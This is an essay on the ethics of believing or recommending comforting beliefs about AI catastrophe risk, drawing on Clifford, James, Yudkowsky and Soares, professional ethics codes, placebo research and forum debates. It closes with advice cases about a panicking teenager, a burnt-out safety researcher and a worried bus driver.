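People have more control over their beliefs if they try to change them indirectly. Rinard mentions paying attention only to the evidence on one side, and spending time with people who already hold the belief. She compares evidence to orange juice for someone who can't swallow cod liver oil on its own. The juice makes it possible to drink the oil, but the person drinks the oil for their health. Likewise, a few reassuring facts might allow Joan to believe that AI is safe, and she might then let herself believe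 it because she wants to sleep.

Someone who wants to suffer less could probably lower her standards of evidence, but the methods have side effects. If she drops her worried friends and fills her memory with good news, she will also misjudge questions she wanted to get right. It would work best if she forgot why she chose her calmer friends, since remembering might make her doubt what they say.

In *Doublethink (Choosing to be Biased)*, Yudkowsky argues that nobody can rationally choose to lower their standards of evidence to suffer less. To know whether a bias would leave you better off, you need an accurate picture of the danger. Once you have that picture, you can't forget it at will, and if you choose without it, you don't know what you are risking. His example is a driver who overrates his own skill and doesn't bother with a seat belt. He may be happily unconcerned for a year before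 he crashes. To judge whether his peace of mind was worth the risk, he would have needed to know how well he really drove.

The first premise is too strong, because it can be enough to know the *most* harm a bias could do. If Joan's only decision that depends on her beliefs about AI is whether to give $100 to a campaign, she can work out that a mistake would lose at most the good that $100 could do. She only needs to know how little her money would do whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%, not which estimate is right.

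Yudkowsky would answer that people are bad at listing what they don't know. They check their memory for dangers, find none, and conclude that there are none. In early 2022, a bookkeeper could easily have thought that AI didn't affect any of her decisions. By the end of 2026, AI bears on her job, her savings and her daughter's choice of degree. If she had accepted a comforting belief about AI on weak evidence in 2022, she would have had no particular reason to reconsider it.

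He is less convincing when he says that anyone who understands the choice cannot have this kind of happiness. His argument shows that it is hard to adopt a bias deliberately after weighing it up, but most people who deceive themselves never plan to. Like the students who kept retesting an unwelcome medical result, they are a little less critical whenever the news is good.

In *Dark Arts of Rationality*, Nate Soares proposed keeping useful false beliefs in mental compartments, to get their benefits without giving up the accurate ones. He knew that his willpower ran out, but while studying he treated "My Willpower Does Not Deplete" as an absolute fact, and found that he gave up less often. He never fully believed it, and he advised readers to check such beliefs regularly against what they actually believed.

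Joan could try the same thing, telling herself at bedtime that everything will be fine and returning to her 20% estimate when she reviews her savings. This would avoid the worst of Yudkowsky's objection, because she would still have the accurate estimate when she needed it. But she would have to keep the two beliefs separate when she is tired, and Soares warned that false beliefs can spread beyond the situations they were meant for.

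Soares later disowned the essay. He now says that people can get all the same benefits without making their beliefs less accurate. That seems likely in Joan's case. "Nothing I do tonight will make any difference" is true, and it might help her fall asleep just as well as "everything will be fine".

### When would James allow a leap?

James held that people may let their feelings settle a question only if the evidence can't, and only if the choice is what he called a genuine option. It must be *live*, meaning that both answers seem like real possibilities to the person. It must be *forced*, meaning that the person can't avoid choosing. And it must be *momentous*, meaning that the chance is rare, a lot is at stake, and the choice can't easily be reversed, as with an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

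| Condition | Does Joan's choice about AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| Live | Yes, she can imagine either outcome |
| Forced | Apparently not, because she can simply say "20%" |
| Momentous | Partly, because the stakes are enormous but she can change her mind next month |
| Evidence can't settle it | Only for now, because new evidence keeps arriving |

Joan's best reply concerns the second condition. James thought religion was a forced option because a person who waits for proof loses the benefits of faith just as surely as one who rejects it. Similarly, Joan loses sleep by staying at 20% just as surely as she would by believing in doom. But if losing out on comfort is enough to make a choice forced, every comforting belief is a forced option, and the condition excludes very little. Her justification then depends on whether the evidence can settle the question.

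James said that in dealing with the physical world, people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth", and that they should wait for the evidence because there is seldom any hurry. Whether a particular AI system would try to kill people is largely a question of this kind, and Joan's opinion won't change the answer.

James made an exception for facts that depend on people's faith in one another. A few robbers can loot a train because they trust each other, while each passenger expects that if he resisted, he would be shot before anyone else joined him. If the passengers believed that everyone would resist together, they would, and nobody would try to rob trains. He thought it absurd to forbid people to believe ahead of the evidence in such cases.

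Part of the AI problem does look like this. Governments and companies may each be willing to slow down only if they expect the others to do so, and a campaigner who is sure that nobody will cooperate has little reason to start. So James gives Joan some justification for believing that people can work together to prevent a catastrophe, but much less for believing that there is nothing to prevent. The passengers in his example stand up to the robbers because they expect each other to do the same, rather than because they think the robbers are harmless.

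James also objected more generally that Clifford's rule favors one of two different aims, avoiding errors, over the other, believing truths. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but misses every truth. James argued that the rule reflects a fear of being fooled, and he saw no proof that being fooled by hope is worse than being fooled by fear.

That is a good point about beliefs that people must either hold or not hold, but it is weaker when they can state a probability. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of catastrophe, and we penalize an estimate by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if there is a catastrophe, 0 if there isn't). An estimate of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for an estimate of 2% and 0.80 for certainty of doom. Joan doesn't have to choose between being too hopeful and being too fearful, because the estimate that fits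 her evidence has the lowest expected penalty.

James's view doesn't easily support someone with no influence at all, because he measured belief by action. He said in a footnote that a religious faith that prompted no different actions would be superfluous, but Joan wants the belief mainly for how it would make her feel.

### What the comfort costs

If Rinard is right, Joan should weigh the benefits of a comforting belief against its harms. Suppose a precaution costs $5 and prevents a $50 loss if the danger is real. At a 10% risk, it prevents an average loss of $5, so it breaks even. If the evidence supports a 20% risk, it prevents an average loss of $10, which is $5 more than it costs. Someone who has talked themselves down to 2% thinks it prevents an average loss of only $1, so they drop it.

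| | Stays at 20% | Lowers estimate to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from the precaution | 5 | 0 (drops it) |
| Relief | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |
| Total if there is no precaution to take | 0 | 3 |

The relief doesn't make up for the bad decision in the third row. In the last row there is no decision to make worse, so on this count the relief is pure gain. Joan will often be in that situation, because a private person can do very little to protect herself from something that would kill everyone.

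A mistaken estimate does harm only if it changes a decision. If Joan moved from 20% to 12%, she would still take the precaution. If the evidence had supported 8%, dropping to 2% would not have changed her decision. But people face many decisions, each with its own probability threshold for acting. If the stake is always 50 and the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, treating a 20% risk as 2% causes an average loss of about 0.8 units per decision. Four such decisions would cancel all of Joan's relief.

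By the same arithmetic, small distortions are better than large ones. If Joan moved her estimate only half as far, from 20% to 11%, her expected loss would fall to a quarter, or 0.2 units per decision. If that also gave her half the relief, she would get twice as much relief per unit of loss. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker made a general argument of this kind in 2005, concluding that people who enjoy looking forward to good things are best off with slightly optimistic beliefs. Joan would find it hard to follow this advice, because she can't choose the size of her error precisely, and to check that it was still small she would have to remember the estimate she was trying to forget.

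She should also compare the comforting belief with other ways to feel better. Suppose an acceptance-based therapy would give her relief worth 2. If she can take the precaution, staying at 20% and having the therapy is worth 7, compared with 3 for the comforting belief. If no precaution is available, the belief is still better, at 3 compared with 2, provided it works and lasts. The 3 may be too high, since comforting beliefs seem to make people only slightly happier on average.

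Suppose a policy official decides about the same precaution for a million people. It would take 5 units from each person and protect each from a loss of 50. If the official drops it to feel better, the public loses 5 million units in expectation, and the official gains 3. No realistic amount of personal distress could balance this. An official who can't bear to think about the danger should get help or let someone else decide.

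Pragmatic encroachment gives a second reason to hold the official to a higher standard. Fogal's *Reasons and Belief* distinguishes this view from the pragmatism that Rinard defends. On a common version, comfort is never a reason to believe anything, but people need more evidence when a mistake would be worse. Even if Joan and the official read the same report, Joan might have enough evidence to take it for granted that the next year will be safe, while the official does not.

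The comforting belief can do more good than harm for a person in severe distress. If fear has left someone unable to work or look after their children, relief might be worth 30 units, more than the 5 they would lose by dropping the precaution. An evidentialist can still say that their belief is unjustified, but it would be harsh to blame them for it. The pragmatist case depends on there being no better treatment, so someone this unwell should first find out whether there is one.

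Joan has some influence through her vote. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose one candidate would take a precaution worth 5 units to each of 300 million people, and the other would not. Deciding the election would be worth 1.5 billion units, so Joan's vote would be worth about 25 units. If a comforting belief had more than a 12% chance of making her vote for the wrong candidate, the expected loss would be greater than her 3 units of relief.

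Nearly all of that loss would fall on other people. It depends on the candidates differing sharply over AI and on Joan voting on that issue. In many elections neither will be true, and then her belief does almost no harm through her vote.

**Careers.** A career is different because one person makes the whole decision and may have a real effect on the danger. An engineer with an offer from an AI company has obvious motives for believing that its work is safe. The salary is good, her friends work there, and the belief would save her from guilt as well as fear. Her position is much like that of Clifford's shipowner. People also often form their views long before they know whether they will have any influence. A student who adopts a comforting belief at 19, when his opinion makes no difference, may still hold it when he is advising a minister at 30.

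**Other people's beliefs.** Joan's calm may also mislead people who take it as evidence, because they might not know that she, like the neighbour who dislikes frightening ideas, would be a poor guide to the danger. Clifford thought even a villager who says a few slow sentences in the alehouse can help keep a superstition alive. Joan can limit this effect by admitting that she tries not to think about AI, so that her listeners know how much weight to give her opinion.

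### When everyone wants to be comfortable

These harms may be small for each person but large in total. Suppose a million people each gain 3 units of well-being from a comforting belief, and each person's complacency lowers the well-being of everyone in the group by a hundred-thousandth of a unit. Joan will hardly notice the harm from her own belief, but the group loses 10 units in total because of it. If everyone in the group does the same, each person gains 3 units and loses 10.

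In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby refuses false comfort for a collective reason. If convenient beliefs caused the danger from AI, then frightened people who adopt pleasant beliefs add to that danger.

The argument depends on comfortable beliefs being a major reason why people don't act, which is doubtful for the general public. Many Americans tell pollsters that they expect AI to destroy humanity, yet do nothing about it. Something other than optimism seems to stop them, such as the feeling that they can't change anything. Not everyone building AI believes it is safe either, as Hubinger's warnings from inside Anthropic show. Companies may keep building it because they expect their rivals to, whatever their staff believe.

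Ruby's argument is stronger when applied to the few thousand executives, investors and officials whose decisions directly affect the danger. Many of them would lose money or status if they took the danger more seriously. The argument also gives Joan a reason not to spread comforting claims she hasn't checked, but less reason to stay awake at night, since an exhausted person is unlikely to do much about AI either.

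### Exaggerating the danger to stay motivated

People can also lower their standards for frightening claims because fear is useful to them. In Clifford's second, less famous example, some members of an island society become convinced that a religious group is stealing children from their families. They publish the accusations and do their best to ruin the accused. A commission finds that the accused are innocent and that the accusers could easily have discovered this. The accusers sincerely thought they were protecting children, but Clifford judges them just as he judges the shipowner. He adds that they would be no more honourable if a later inquiry found the accused guilty.

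Soares did something similar to himself on purpose. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he explained that he had convinced his intuitions that he had a hard deadline of 15 years before a hostile AI arrived. When he thought carefully, he expected it to take decades and saw hostile AI as one possibility among many. But he struggled to care about something so distant and uncertain, and the false deadline made him work much harder.

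This was milder than what the accusers did, because Soares kept his considered estimate and told his readers what he was doing. It may even have corrected an error. If someone feels too calm about a danger they believe in, as Carlsmith did, a little added fear could bring their gut feeling closer to their real opinion. But Soares didn't recommend the technique. He warned that it could cause guilt, intense stress and a painful conflict between beliefs, and noted that intuitions take over when a person is tired or distracted.

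The 15 years will be up in 2029, close to the dates some forecasters now give for AI that outperforms the best human experts. By Clifford's standard, this doesn't vindicate the deadline, because Soares had no good evidence for it in 2014, as he said himself.

Exaggerating a risk also leads to bad decisions, for the same reason that playing it down for comfort does. If the evidence supports a 5% risk and a campaigner convinces herself it is 20%, she will give up 5 units for a precaution that averts an expected loss of only 2.5, and she may persuade her friends to do the same. If they later find out that she inflated the figure, they will have less reason to listen to her when she has better evidence.

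The campaigner, like the frightened person who wants to feel better, can usually get what she needs without changing her estimate of the risk. Engineers design bridges to carry far more than the expected load because a collapse would kill people, even if they don't think a collapse is likely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can work just as hard to prevent it as someone who puts it at 50%, because a one-in-20 chance of everyone dying is already a very good reason to work.

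## What may one advise a frightened person to do or believe?

A friend, therapist or writer may recommend anything that would still seem sensible to the frightened person if they knew the adviser's real reason for recommending it. Most good advice passes this test, including advice to sleep more, see a doctor or read less news. Advice to believe that AI is safe usually fails if the adviser's only reason is that the belief is soothing, because few people can keep believing something once they know it was recommended only to soothe them.

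Someone who has suicidal thoughts, is losing touch with reality (psychosis) or is thinking of hurting people needs urgent professional care, and nobody should respond by debating AI. Winning the argument might not make them safe, since a person who plans to die because they put the chance of doom at 90% may still plan to at 50%. A suicidal person can call or text 988 in the United States, or ring Samaritans on 116 123 in Britain and Ireland. If anyone is in immediate danger, someone should call the emergency services. Friends sometimes avoid asking about suicide for fear of suggesting it, but Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

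### Why advice needs more justification than a private choice

If Joan talks herself into feeling safe, she makes the choice, gets the relief and suffers much of the resulting harm. If her sister talks her into it, Joan still suffers the harm, but from a choice her sister made.

The sister also knows less than Joan about what the belief would affect. Joan could go through her decisions and check, but her sister would mostly be guessing. In the earlier example, therapy left Joan 4 units better off than a comforting belief if the belief would make her drop a useful precaution, and 1 unit worse off if she had none to drop. So the sister should recommend therapy if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that Joan's estimate affects any of her decisions.

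Insincere reassurance can also damage trust. Suppose Joan's sister says "I think we'll be fine" 90% of the time when she believes it and 10% of the time when she doesn't. Her saying it is then good evidence that she believes it. If she says it 90% of the time either way, because she can't bear to see Joan upset, Joan learns nothing from hearing it. Once Joan notices, her sister can no longer reassure her even when there is good news.

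A writer's mistakes also spread further. Someone who gives bad advice to 10,000 readers may harm hundreds of them and hear from two.

### Where the limits come from

Joan's adviser may be wrong about the danger, so she needs to know their real opinion to compare it with other people's. The American Psychological Association (APA) has a similar rule for psychologists. Under its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2002), last amended in 2016, psychologists aim to be accurate and truthful. The code leaves some room for deception that might do more good than harm, but psychologists who use it must consider the consequences and repair any mistrust it causes. The integrity principle in a 2024 draft revision of the code contains no such exception. The draft was still under discussion in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme of convention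 sessions.

Joan's sister can be honest without volunteering everything she thinks. She can decline to say how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is, as long as she doesn't give a falsely low estimate.

Joan will have to live with the results, so she should have the final say. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge will certainly collapse and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If it only *might* collapse, the bystander should warn him and let him decide. Advising Joan about AI is nearly always like the second case, since nobody is certain what will happen and there is time to talk.

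Psychologists must therefore obtain informed consent, in language the client can understand. If a client can't legally consent, they still explain what they propose, ask the client to agree, and seek permission from someone with legal authority. Friends can do something similar by asking Joan whether she wants to talk about the forecast or about how she has been sleeping. The philosopher George Tsai (2014) argues that offering someone even a good argument can be paternalistic if it shows distrust in her ability to think for herself. An uninvited lecture on why Joan shouldn't worry could easily show that distrust.

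Advisers are often competent in only part of the problem. A therapist may know a great deal about insomnia and nothing about AI, and the reverse may be true of an AI researcher. The APA code requires psychologists to stay within their competence and, in new fields without agreed training, to take reasonable steps to make sure their work is sound. A therapist could read enough to learn that some AI researchers share Joan's fear, without having to estimate the probability of catastrophe.

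An adviser has a duty to avoid harm when calming people as well as when alarming them. Reassurance can lead someone to drop a useful precaution, and a warning can disrupt their sleep for a month. In either case, the adviser should consider people who depend on the listener, such as Joan's daughter.

Advisers may also have something to gain. Psychologists must turn down a role if their interests could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or expose the client to harm. Friends, employers and favourite writers usually have some stake in what a person believes, so that rule would be too strict for everyone else, but other advisers can say what their stake is.

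Finally, advice should leave people able to change their minds if the adviser turns out to be wrong. The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) describes manipulation as moving someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal. If Joan's sister thinks 20% is reasonable and frightens Joan up to 60% or soothes her down to 2%, she is manipulating Joan. But on this account, someone who sincerely thinks that all fear of AI is irrational isn't manipulating Joan by pushing her towards calm, whatever tricks they use. So advisers need limits on their methods as well as their aims. They shouldn't teach Joan to treat every future doubt as a symptom, or every hopeful thought as denial.

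The APA's rules exclude purely private conduct, so they don't bind Joan's sister, but the reasons behind them mostly apply to her. She probably knows better than a therapist what Joan wants, but she is less likely to notice when a problem is beyond her ability.

### Can someone consent to a comforting belief?

Suppose Joan's doctor thinks she would be happier if she believed that AI was safe. To get her informed consent, the doctor would have to explain that the belief is meant to treat her insomnia, which has no bearing on whether AI is safe. Understanding this would make the belief hard for Joan to hold. If the doctor simply told her that AI was safe, she might believe it, but she wouldn't have consented to being deceived.

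Doctors have argued about the same problem with placebos, such as sugar pills, which have no specific effect on the patient's condition. In a 2006 report, the American Medical Association's ethics council said it was unethical to use placebos without the patient's knowledge. After hearing testimony that telling patients "would nullify the placebo effect," delegates sent the report back, according to Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* (2006).

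The AMA now allows a doctor to give a placebo without revealing exactly when, if the patient cooperates and gives general consent in advance. For example, a patient might agree to try several pills over two months, knowing that one of them is inert but not which one. The philosopher Anne Barnhill criticised the policy in a 2012 essay, as American Medical News (2012) reported. One possible objection to the policy is that doctors often prescribe real drugs without explaining how they work, and "this helps many people" may be true of a placebo. But most patients who heard this would assume that the pill contained a drug, and the doctor would know it.

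Placebos can also work when patients know they are taking them. In a 2010 trial, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome either pills described to them as placebos or no treatment. After three weeks, 59% of those who took the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers had told patients that placebos can have powerful effects, so the patients had a reason to expect benefit even though they knew the pills were inert.

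Later reviews found similar benefits for other complaints. *Open-label placebos* (Spille, Fendel and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of problems such as stress, sadness and test anxiety in 1,201 people who were not patients. Open placebos improved people's own reports by 0.43 standard deviations, so the average person who took one did better than about 67% of the comparison group. They had no clear effect on objective measures. *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population in open-label placebo* (Buergler, Sezer and colleagues, 2023) concluded that open placebos could help both patients and healthy people compared with no treatment. But people usually know whether they have been given a pill, so some may have reported feeling better because they thought they should.

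These trials suggest that Joan's friends could comfort her without deceiving her. A cup of tea at the same time every night might help even if she knows there is nothing special about the tea. But the trials don't show that she could adopt a belief she knows is false. The patients didn't have to believe that the pills contained a drug, but Joan's proposed treatment consists entirely of believing that AI is safe.

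The AMA also tells doctors not to give a placebo merely to placate a difficult patient, because this puts the doctor's convenience first. Many people likewise tell a frightened friend "it'll be fine" because they are tired and want the conversation to end. The AMA recommends reassurance and encouragement instead, and Joan's sister can offer both by promising to call in the morning.

### Agreeing in advance

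While she is calm, Joan could ask her sister not to mention AI after dinner, to save new forecasts for their next quarterly review, and to remind her on bad nights that nothing needs doing before morning. The AMA considers it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies when the patient can't make an informed decision. Joan would have asked her sister to hold the forecasts back, so she would have both known and consented.

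Suppose Joan asks her sister to pass on all the good news about AI and none of the bad. If her sister follows AI closely and says nothing for a month, Joan can infer that the news was bad, and she may imagine something worse than what happened. It would be better for her sister to hold back good and bad news alike until the review, so that Joan can't infer anything from her silence.

The agreement also needs exceptions and an end date. If Joan made it in January 2026, when the AI Futures Project's forecasts were getting longer, she might not have wanted it to cover the sudden change in November. She could ask her sister to tell her at once about news that affects an urgent decision, and to check every few months whether she still wants the arrangement.

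Her sister's choice is harder if Joan calls at 2 a.m. and demands to know the latest forecast. Joan was calm when she agreed that her sister should refuse, but now she is frightened and wants an answer. Her sister could remind her of the agreement once, then answer truthfully if she insists. This will sometimes spoil a night's sleep, but otherwise Joan could end the arrangement only when she seemed calm enough to satisfy her sister.

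Agreeing in advance to be lied to would follow the AMA's compromise quite closely, but it would work badly. She could ask her sister to tell her, at some unspecified time in the next year, that experts had solved alignment. If she remembered the agreement, she would doubt all good news for a year, including any that was true. If she forgot it, she might make decisions based on the lie, and her sister would have to keep track of them.

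### What a clinician can say about AI

A clinician can judge whether Joan is ill without judging the forecasts. Some AI researchers would agree with her if she said that AI may kill everyone within ten years. But if she says that a chatbot has chosen her to prevent it and is sending her signs through advertisements, she may be psychotic, and she needs urgent help even if AI is dangerous. She could hold a defensible opinion about AI and also have a delusion about it.

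Jo lists overestimating probability among the errors that cognitive behavioural therapy corrects, but a therapist can't correct Joan's 20% without knowing the right figure. Jo also suggests teaching patients to see AI as one of many tools that they can understand and manage. This may help a translator who is afraid to try new software. But that view is a forecast when applied to the AI systems of the 2030s, and many of the people who build such systems would dispute it.

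The therapist might say, "I can't tell you whether 20% is right, but I can help you stop checking the news forty times a day." Acceptance-based methods suit this approach because they don't require anyone to decide whether the forecast is right. If Joan asks what the therapist believes, a short, honest answer is probably better than a refusal, which she may take as a sign that the therapist is hiding something or thinks she is deluded.

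Some therapists share their clients' fear of AI. Under the APA code, psychologists whose personal problems may interfere with their work should get help or advice and consider whether to limit what they do. The same should apply to therapists who are so sure the danger is nonsense that they can't listen to a client describe it.

### "Here's the exit"

Joan's sister can watch her face and change the subject, but someone who posts on a forum can't tell whether a reader is bored or close to a breakdown.

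In late 2022, Valentine published "Here's the exit" for readers who were in severe distress about AI and wanted a way out. Valentine had been through something similar in 2015 and 2016, including a brush with severe depression and suicide. The essay compares the forum's talk of doom to an addictive game. Valentine argues that people use absorbing thoughts about AI to cover an old pain they can't bear to feel. The thoughts alarm the body, and the alarm makes the thoughts seem more real. Valentine advises readers to pause when the thoughts come, notice their feet and breathing, and let the feeling be there for a few seconds, repeating this many times and with kindness toward themselves.

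One reader wished they had seen this advice in 2018, when they were spiralling. Another still thought AI might kill everyone, but said the advice would have made them healthier and more useful. Someone else knew two people whose panic about the environment seemed to hide an anxiety disorder, so they didn't get help for it.

However, the essay addresses a wider audience than people like these. It says that you have to live in "a kind of mental illusion" to be terrified of the end of the world. Several readers replied that they expected AI to wipe out humanity but had no such inner experience. One said they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying.

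Valentine also explains away disagreement in the essay. Valentine expected readers to ask what they should do about the real danger, and told them that their need for an answer came from the addiction. A reader who objects therefore seems to confirm the diagnosis. One critic pointed out that the same argument would work against anyone who cares about anything, such as a baseball fan who denies being addicted to suffering. Another said that Valentine was trying to disarm readers' criticism and pressure them into accepting a new story about themselves.

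Valentine denied this, saying that the essay was an invitation to people who felt trapped and was never meant to be rigorous. Valentine wrote "I truly do not care" about its shortcomings by the forum's standards of evidence. That attitude would be reasonable towards one desperate friend, who needs help more than a careful argument, but much less so towards thousands of strangers, because the writer can't know which of them the diagnosis fits. One reader, who already used similar methods and agreed with much of the advice, felt awful and helpless while skimming the essay and stopped.

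Readers also disputed the claim that a bodily state of emergency is a mistake unless one's survival depends on the next few minutes. One imagined being locked in a room without water, behind a door with a five-digit combination lock. Trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours, so survival depends on acting now even though death is days away. Another replied that a pounding heart still wouldn't help, because trying combinations requires patience. The reply seems right about panic, but the example shows that urgency can be reasonable without a threat in the next few minutes.

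A few small changes would have made the essay much safer. One critic would have welcomed a version that said *some* people may fear AI because of pain unrelated to AI, and explained how to tell whether you are one of them. Others suggested a list of signs that readers could check, or a note at the top saying who it was for, which Valentine agreed might have helped. Valentine's later essay, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, comes closer to this. It presents the trauma hypothesis as a possibility, calls for a way of checking "what's true here first", and gives a date for reconsidering.

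Valentine has also said there is basically no point in people working on AI risk until they have dealt with this pattern, or can at least notice and stop it. Some readers thought this advice could paralyse people too. One said that they and several friends had got stuck on the idea that they had to heal before they could do anything.

### Advisers with something to gain

An AI company benefits if its staff and customers are calm. Suppose an engineer at such a company can't sleep because she thinks its next model is dangerous, and the company pays for a counsellor. The counsellor should tell her at the start who the client is, what the company will learn and what will stay private, as the APA code requires of psychologists who work through organisations. If the counsellor treats her fear only as a symptom, she may stay in her job while the company misses a warning about the model. A manager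 who wants to reassure her should show her the safety tests or let her question the people who ran them, rather than just tell her that the model passed.

Chatbots raise a similar problem, because a frightened person who asks one whether AI will kill everyone gets an answer from a product whose maker has a stake in the answer. Jo advises clinicians to find out whether patients use chatbots for reassurance, and to watch for people who turn to them instead of friends or treatment.

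Campaigners benefit from fear, because frightened people donate, march and share posts. This doesn't mean that they exaggerate, and many began campaigning because they were frightened themselves. But they are badly placed to tell a supporter that she has done enough and should take a month off, so they should encourage her to seek that advice from someone who doesn't need her help.

### What those who warn owe their audience

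Frightening people changes their behaviour, at least a little. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 127 papers on fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a threat. Most were about health. Compared with other messages or none, the fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something effective about the threat, and 0.21 when it didn't.

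Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) used stricter criteria and so included far fewer studies. They found that increasing the threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to do something about it. In an earlier meta-analysis, Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) found that strong fear with little practical help produced the most defensive reactions, such as dismissing the message. So researchers disagree about whether fear works by itself, but they agree that adding practical steps helps.

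It is hard to know how much of this applies to AI. A smoker who quits greatly reduces his own risk, whereas Joan's letter to a politician barely changes hers. A campaigner who copied the successful health messages might falsely tell her that her letter will save her daughter. The campaigner could honestly say that many letters together might influence a vote, and that writing one takes 20 minutes. The meta-analyses also measured persuasion, not harm, so a message could count as a success even if it kept half its readers awake at night.

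tcelferact made a related request on a forum for effective altruists. Posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were so hard to bear that tcelferact was using the forum less. tcelferact didn't want anyone to censor a realistic assessment, but asked writers to consider what action they wanted readers to take. Yudkowsky's letter to *Time* magazine passed this test, because it was harrowing but asked people to support particular policies.

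Others replied that when truth and comfort conflict, writers should choose truth. One reader suggested labels that would let overwhelmed people hide pessimistic posts, or only the less practical ones. tcelferact disliked the idea of filtering out only bad news about AI, for much the same reason that Joan's sister shouldn't pass on only good news. The best policy is probably to add a practical step whenever there is one, and to publish important bad news even if there isn't. A writer who has no step to suggest can say so, which at least saves readers from searching for one.

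In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine makes a similar point with the example of a toddler who is about to chew a toxic marker. Taking the marker away causes a tantrum, but the child may happily trade it for a colourful whisk. Similarly, people who hear only about a future to avoid might need to hear about one they would want.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) compares the harms of erring in each direction. Too much optimism could lead decision-makers to press on recklessly with unsafe technology, while too much pessimism could lead researchers and the public to give up. He noticed the second danger after Yudkowsky's bleak essays of 2022, because many safety researchers admired Yudkowsky. A writer who shaded estimates of the risk upwards for executives and downwards for tired researchers would soon lose the trust of both, because both groups read the same posts. One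 forum member said that his brother had decided not to worry about AI at all because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. The writer's own estimate, with a date and a clear account of who disagrees, is more useful to everyone.

A plea from a frightened newcomer shows what happens when people hear warnings without this context. A content writer, she first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. She decided to learn more around the time the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, and was soon worrying that AI would kill her. She spent a month looking for an article on what most experts believed. She found a survey of AI researchers with a median estimate of around 5%, forecasters who put the risk below 1%, and prominent safety experts who put it above 50%. She wrote that it was like having "received diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". She had no technical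 skills to offer, her friends thought the whole thing was ridiculous, and she could hardly bring herself to save money or look after her mental health. She asked readers how they coped and how worried they were.

One person replied that writing honestly about her confusion was a real contribution, which was kind and gave her something to do. They also said that extinction from AI was plausible, but so was extinction from supervolcanoes. Someone else objected that the chance of a supervolcano killing everyone this century was well under one in 10,000. It turned out that the first person had used "plausible" to mean any chance at all, and the discussion moved on to the philosophy of probability. The comparison was true in that sense, but it didn't help someone trying to decide whether the chance of extinction from AI was 1% or 50%.

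A better reply might have told her that the experts disagree, so she hadn't missed the answer, and then given the writer's own estimate. It could have added that nobody needed her to settle the question, that another month of searching probably wouldn't help, and that a doctor could help with her anxiety whoever was right.

### Three cases

**A panicking teenager.** Leo, who is 15, has watched videos about AI all evening. At midnight he asks his father whether everyone is going to die. He is breathing fast and can't feel his hands. Before discussing the facts, his father should stay with him until the panic passes, which usually takes minutes, and find out whether he has thought about hurting himself.

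When Leo is calmer, his father could truthfully tell him that some experts are very worried, that most of the AI researchers in the surveys thought extinction was unlikely, and that it isn't a 15-year-old's job to prevent it. If his father hasn't looked into it, he doesn't know that it's all nonsense, and if he says so, Leo can quickly find people who disagree. He can be more paternalistic than he would be with an adult, for instance by taking Leo's phone at night, but he should explain why. If Leo is still frightened most days a few weeks later, Leo should see a doctor. The Finnish teenagers who often feared nuclear war were more likely than others to be struggling five years later, though the fear itself may not have been the cause.

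**A burnt-out safety researcher.** Priya has worked 60 hours a week on AI safety for a year and now cries before meetings. Her decisions might affect the danger, so a friend could do real harm by persuading her that it is small. Her manager believes in the work and needs her to finish a project, so he shouldn't be her main source of advice about whether to rest.

A manager might tell a frightened employee that time is too short for a break. Suppose she could work 60 hours a week for two years before she had to quit, or 40 hours a week for five years. If only the next two years matter, the longer hours give 50% more work. If all five matter, the shorter hours give two-thirds more. Overwork is better only if she thinks there is more than a two-in-three chance that nothing she does after the second year will count, and even that assumes she works as well when she is exhausted. Her manager can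 show her this calculation, but she should use her own forecast. She may also decide that her health matters more than the total amount of work she does, and he shouldn't try to make her feel guilty about that.

He can fix some things without discussing AI, such as her workload and the date her contract ends. He should also offer her a therapist who doesn't report to him, and accept that she may decide to leave.

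Marcus drives a bus and has two small children. He heard about Coxon's resignation on the radio and has slept badly since. He asks Ana, a friend who follows AI closely and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%, to tell him that the danger is just hype.

Ana can't say that honestly. She can ask whether he wants her real opinion, and if he does, give it briefly and mention that some well-informed people think her estimate is far too high and others far too low. If he doesn't, she can tell him that he is free to leave the subject alone, because nothing he does this week depends on it. She might offer to let him know if that changes.

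Suppose Marcus later hears from someone else that the warnings are a marketing trick, believes it, and starts sleeping again. Ana didn't deceive him, and she has no duty to seek him out and frighten him. But she should tell him what she thinks if he asks, or if he is about to rely on the belief, for example by putting his savings into an AI company.
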